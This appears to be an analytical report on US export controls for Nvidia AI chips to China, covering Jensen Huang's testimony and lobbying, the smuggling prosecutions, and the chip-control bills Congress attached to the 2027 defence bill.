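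The delay over the Entity List is harder to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Lotz and Pantazi also reported a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was delaying action, and that he had received a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship. His reasons, and whether Nvidia had anything to do with them, are still unknown.

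### Nvidia's part in the H200 conditions

Teter's interview produced the most direct evidence that Nvidia influenced policy. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. The Chinese companies sent back edits, and Teter joined a call with US agencies to pass on their position. These details come from a committee summary reported in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), a Reuters story.

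Regulators often ask companies whether a proposed rule would work in practice, and Nvidia could not promise much about its buyers without asking them. But the conditions were meant to restrain those buyers. The Pentagon alleges that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have the backing of China's military, and the three companies' views reached the US government through Nvidia, which stood to profit from the sales. This is good evidence that Nvidia helped draft the terms. It is much weaker evidence that Nvidia influenced Trump's decision to allow the sales, and it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

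Teter spoke to government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). He also helped direct nearly $10.5 million of lobbying through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. The association represents the whole industry, so the full sum is a poor measure of Nvidia's own effort.

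### Huang's changing statements on diversion

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. He told Scott under oath on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

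That answer was narrower than the accusation, because Megaspeed is one customer and the earlier claim covered all diversion. In his opening statement, which was also narrower, Huang said only that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This could be true even if smuggling were widespread, because Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, data centres and cloud companies, and a later owner may smuggle them.

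Nvidia was suspicious of Megaspeed by the middle of 2025. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes in its data centres. That impression did not prove smuggling, but from then on, a flat statement that there was no evidence of diversion would have been hard to defend without mentioning the inspections.

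Lawmakers care whether Nvidia's statements are accurate because export licensing relies on what the seller tells the government, including its certification that H200s will not serve military users. At the hearing, Warren asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had described the risk of Chinese military access accurately. Huang defended the company's argument that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. If Nvidia was wrong about diversion, officials have less reason to accept its claims about military use without checking them.

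It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for checking export compliance. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Mast, Huang told House members Teter was ultimately responsible. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said Teter had denied this. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had since created new compliance positions and developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps locate its chips.

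### The replies of Nvidia and the administration

Huang denies giving Alice Huang sensitive information and says Nvidia complied with export controls. Trump has called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure". Attorney General Todd Blanche said on a programme on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. He said the company had cooperated in several export investigations, and he blamed brokers who had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. On the same programme, Moolenaar called Huang's testimony "not credible".

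Blanche's finding has a narrow basis. The Justice Department never formally investigated Huang before his return, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Blanche relied on investigations into two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. Those investigations found no evidence that Huang had knowingly sent sensitive technology to China or acted as its agent, but Nvidia was not their target. US agencies did not open a counterintelligence investigation of Huang either, because they had no information they thought would justify one.

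The finding may well be correct, and Nvidia did give investigators documents and interviews. But most of these lawmakers are asking whether Huang had too much say over export controls, which he could have had without breaking any law.

Trump's part in the reinstatement also raised questions about his relationship with Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. Schumer had already asked whether anyone told officials not to investigate because of that relationship, and what Trump knew when he invited Huang onto Air Force One. The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump about the affair in May, the month of that flight.

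### Whether access changed the decisions

Huang's contacts with Trump and other Republicans can be set beside the export decisions made at about the same time.

| Date | Contact or gift | Export policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Reported dinner at Mar-a-Lago | The administration requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | Press account of Huang persuading Trump | The administration allows H20 sales again |
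| October 2025 | Reuters names Huang as a ballroom donor | Trump and Xi discuss Chinese chip purchases |
| December 2025 | Huang meets Senate Republicans | Trump approves the H200 |
| May 2026 | Huang travels to China with Trump | About ten Chinese buyers already have US clearance |
| November 2026 | Huang is out of office for 11 days | BIS tightens controls on data centres abroad |

Nvidia had contact with the administration before both approvals, but also before a restriction. On 9 April 2025 NPR reported that the administration had backed off its H20 crackdown after the Mar-a-Lago dinner. The administration still imposed the licence requirement that month, so any effect the dinner had was brief.

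The ballroom donation fits the corruption theory better because it came shortly before the H200 approval. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had given $25 million, according to the Decoding Fox News (2026) transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*. Warren had said the gift came from Huang himself. The timing is suspicious, but many technology executives gave to the ballroom, and a donor may want general goodwill rather than a particular decision.

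Trade diplomacy is the main alternative to Nvidia's influence as an explanation. Trump approved the H200 within weeks of meeting Xi, and Democrats had themselves accused him in July of using the H20 as a concession in trade talks. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H200 almost as soon as purchases were allowed, which would be strange if China had sought the chip as a concession. The administration may have misjudged what Xi wanted, or the Chinese government may have wanted the option to buy the chips without becoming dependent on them.

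The administration also made its own argument about competition from Huawei, much the same as Nvidia's. Officials could have reached that view independently, or Huang could have persuaded them, which would be improper only if they accepted his claims without checking them or because of his gifts. Nvidia also did not get everything it might have wanted. Trump took 25% of the proceeds for the government, BIS capped the volume, and Blackwell stayed off the Chinese market.

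BIS announced its tighter rules on chips for foreign data centres on 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The timing could mean that Huang had been holding such rules back, though officials probably needed more than four days to write them, and the scandal gave officials their own reason to look strict.

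The most useful records for judging how much Huang's influence mattered would be the agencies' written advice on the H200 from before 8 December 2025. Bloomberg reported on 21 November that Trump's team was already discussing approving the chip's export, so there should be papers from that period. If the agencies recommended approval before Huang lobbied for it, his influence probably mattered little. If they advised against it and Trump overruled them after speaking to Huang, the case against both men would be much stronger. Call logs and calendars would establish the order of events, and notes from the trade talks would show whether China had asked for the chip.

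Investigators could compare Commerce's first draft of the sales conditions with the Chinese companies' edits and the final text. In the Megaspeed case, they would need to know where each agency stood on adding the company to the Entity List and why Lutnick waited.

Lutnick is due to answer questions about this in public on 17 December. Scott had asked him to appear a week earlier, but Lutnick backed out, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). He agreed to the new date on 2 December, after subpoena threats and White House involvement. The next day the Banking Committee authorised Scott to subpoena him if he fails to appear, on a motion from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Nobody audibly opposed it. Trump called the vote "somewhat insulting" and then said, "Let them issue the subpoena," according to Shalev (2026), in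 *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*. Scott and Warren have also said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

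## The attempt to write chip controls into law

The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, both times without a vote in Congress. A future president could undo the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres just as quickly. The lawmakers therefore want chip controls in a statute, which a president cannot change alone. They have twice tried to attach their bills to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, because a standalone bill would struggle to get time on the Senate floor. The first attempt failed in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and the second was close to succeeding a year later.

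### The GAIN AI Act

The first attempt was Banks's GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. It would have stopped companies from exporting advanced AI chips to China and other rival countries while American customers were still waiting for them. Supporters said that small businesses and start-ups should not have to queue behind Chinese technology giants, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, which included the measure.

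Nvidia said at the time that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. If that was true, the bill would have blocked few sales but still added paperwork and delay to each order.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and, separately, the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to Fortune (2025). Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reports that, at about the same time, two people familiar with the negotiations told Nextgov the final defence bill would probably leave the measure out. The final bill did omit it, and Warren blamed Huang's lobbying. White House opposition alone may have been enough to keep the measure out, since the defence bill needs the president's signature.

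When Huang testified on 3 December 2026, Banks returned to the subject. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and now claimed to support it. In the answer reported by Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, an article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, Huang did not address the spending and said he did not recall the comment.

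Lobbying disclosures cannot confirm Banks's figure either. Companies report a quarterly total and list the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. If the $5 million is Nvidia's total for a year, it probably overstates what the company spent on this bill.

The H200 rule of January 2026 adopted the bill's core principles, according to a press release from Banks's office carried by WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The rule does require exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but BIS wrote that condition and can remove it.

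### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do to an H200 sale

Some senators first tried to ban the H200 outright. Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act four days before Trump approved the chip. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences, for 30 months, for any chip stronger than those China could already buy. A milder bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, gained the most support. Mast introduced it in the House that December, with Moolenaar among the sponsors, and Banks, Warren, Cotton, Ricketts and two other senators introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026.

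The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) bans the strongest chips and sets up a review for weaker ones. It sorts them mainly by "total processing performance", a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. For the H200 that is 989 times 16, or about 15,800, which is below the 21,000 at which the ban begins.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment under the April 2026 Senate bill |
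|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | Licence, after notice to Congress |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Licence, after notice to Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Banned |
| Data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | Banned |

The bill does not ban the sale of H200s to China. The H200 is also slightly below a second limit, which is based on computing power per unit of chip area. But the bill would make a sale considerably harder.

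If Alibaba held a licence for H200s on the day the bill became law, the licence would end at once. Alibaba could apply again, but BIS would have to refuse within one business day, and keep refusing until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill describes what this strategy should contain but sets no deadline for it, so the secretary could shorten the freeze by writing it quickly or block the sales indefinitely by never finishing it.

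Once the freeze ends, BIS can approve the licence, but it must first send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and wait at least 30 days. The committees would see how many chips Alibaba wanted and on what conditions. BIS would also have to certify that Alibaba "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and that the US government has no information suggesting otherwise. The Pentagon already alleges that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu help China's military. It is hard to see how BIS could honestly certify any of them, so the review comes close to a ban for these companies. But BIS, which approved the sales, also does the certifying, and the bill creates no way to challenge a certificate that Congress thinks is false.

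BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory for Americans, and that it would not harm the US lead in total computing power. Both requirements resemble arguments in Moolenaar's letters. He had proposed limiting China's computing power to 10% of the US total, but the bill gives no figure, so officials could decide that almost any single sale is too small to matter.

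### Congress's 30 days

The April Senate text gives the committees only information and time. It does not let Congress block a licence during the 30 days, though the bill's supporters often say it does. Mast's version does, and he also proposed it as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. Under that text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), BIS could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days.

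FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976. But it has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution. Such a resolution goes to the president, who would be asked to sign an objection to a sale his own administration had just proposed. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Mast's text also lacks the special procedures that bring arms-sale resolutions to a quick Senate vote, so passing a resolution against a chip sale and overriding a veto within 30 days would be close to impossible.

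The review might do more to address the charge that Nvidia has too much influence. BIS would have to work with the other agencies that review export licences and give Congress the analysis behind each certificate. For the H200, Warren and her colleagues had to ask for such information by letter.

### Gaps and objections

The lower limit for new chips would make it harder for Nvidia to design another chip like the H800 or H20 that fits just under a threshold. A new chip with half the B200's speed would score about 18,000, below the main limit, but the bill would still ban it because of its launch date. Forkast reported in July that one cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, was still under government review.

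This limit may be too strict, though, when measured against Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold. Huawei's Ascend 950DT would score around 8,000. Nvidia could not sell China a new data-centre chip that scored 5,000, even though Huawei would be making a better one. The ban would then reduce Nvidia's sales without keeping any capability from China. BIS could not adjust the limits until two years after it delivered the strategy, and then only with notice to Congress and a majority vote of the agencies.

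The bill excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It might therefore not cover the 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by October 2026, depending on how Nvidia markets them.

The new burden on exporters comes with some relief. American companies that meet security standards could send chips to most countries without a licence if they kept ownership and control of the chips, did not put most of their computing power abroad, and accepted annual audits or attestations.

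The loss of presidential flexibility is harder to answer, because the sponsors intend it. A president could no longer offer Blackwell to Xi in a trade negotiation, or withdraw the offer of H200s and restore it on the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed Mast's bill in January 2026, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Banks has responded by presenting his version as support for the president. His press release says it will "reinforce President Trump's policy", which is true of Blackwell but less true of the H200, since the April text would cancel every licence the administration has issued.

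### The smuggling cases and the Chip Security Act

Licensing rules have no effect on chips that leave without a licence. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with these, and the criminal cases since then have helped his argument.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the plea on 8 December, the day Trump approved the H200 for export, along with charges against two other men.

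In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to send servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. The indictment did not charge Super Micro itself.

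The sums are large, but they would buy far fewer chips than the estimates of total smuggling. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, Hsu's $160 million would buy 4,000 to 6,400. The whole $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 at most, and fewer in practice, because a server contains other expensive parts. SemiAnalysis's estimate works out at roughly a million H100-equivalents. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high.

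The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco describes this as location verification built into the exported product. Faisal reports that the version under negotiation would also accept inventory monitoring.

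A location check can work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. The test would also expose dummy servers, which an inspector who only counts boxes might miss.

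The check would not recover a smuggled chip, and a smuggler could disconnect the chip. But the chip's failure to respond would at least warn the seller before it filled the customer's next order. The check would not cover chips already in China unless they could run it too.

In August 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals for hidden controls in its chips, which it said would give hackers a way in. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected tracking features in the H20. A tracking requirement could therefore reduce Nvidia's legal sales if foreign buyers come to distrust its chips. But Nvidia weakened its case on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. That suggests tracking is a bearable burden, at least for large customers. The policy does not make a law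 unnecessary, because Nvidia can change it and it does not cover AMD.

Delay is the more likely problem. Huizenga's proposed text for the House defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary produce a list of planned security mechanisms and a roadmap for introducing them, which the department could take a long time to do. The text would also allow the secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, giving exporters an incentive to include them.

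### Remote access and chipmaking equipment

A company in Beijing can train a model on a tracked chip that is legally in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS control this remote use as it controls shipments. BIS acted without it in November. The law would still be useful, because the 2018 act was written with exports in mind, and a cloud company could argue in court that renting out computing time is not an export. Faisal reports that the defence package includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

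The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It is the lawmakers' best answer to Nvidia's warning about Huawei, because if export controls push China to make its own chips, the bill would make that harder. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators have softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version would have forbidden.

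Allies would bear most of the cost. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, while Nvidia has told investors to expect none. China objects to all three bills in the defence package. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

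### The 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, Forkast reported, and later advanced versions of the Chip Security and MATCH acts. By 14 July Banks and Warren had got all three bills into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators agree on before debate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Banks' office reposted, reported that the Blackwell ban had been shortened from two years to 18 months. The April text has no end date for the ban, so the "two years" probably refers to the period in which BIS could not change the limits.

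On the day the news broke, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Their vote also held up the chip controls that two Democrats, Schumer and Warren, had asked for. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only been approved in committee.

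The technology industry opposed all three measures. In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that putting chip controls in the bill would harm the American AI chip industry. By then Huang had resigned, and members of both parties were calling for tougher controls.

Scott, whose Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, had not publicly supported the bills. He first endorsed them on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three and that Scott's was the final approval they needed. According to Faisal, the package bars Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips,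 so Mast's power to block may have returned.

Leaders had not released the final text when Scott gave his approval, and neither chamber had voted on it. If the clause cancelling existing licences survives, every Chinese buyer approved for the H200 would have to seek approval again. If negotiators have dropped it, those buyers could keep their licences, and Nvidia could resume shipments if China let the chips in. Congress also has little time, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

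The Trump administration had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July, but its earlier opposition to the GAIN AI Act and to Mast's bill suggests that it would prefer to keep its discretion over chip exports. A veto would mean rejecting the whole defence bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill once before, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.
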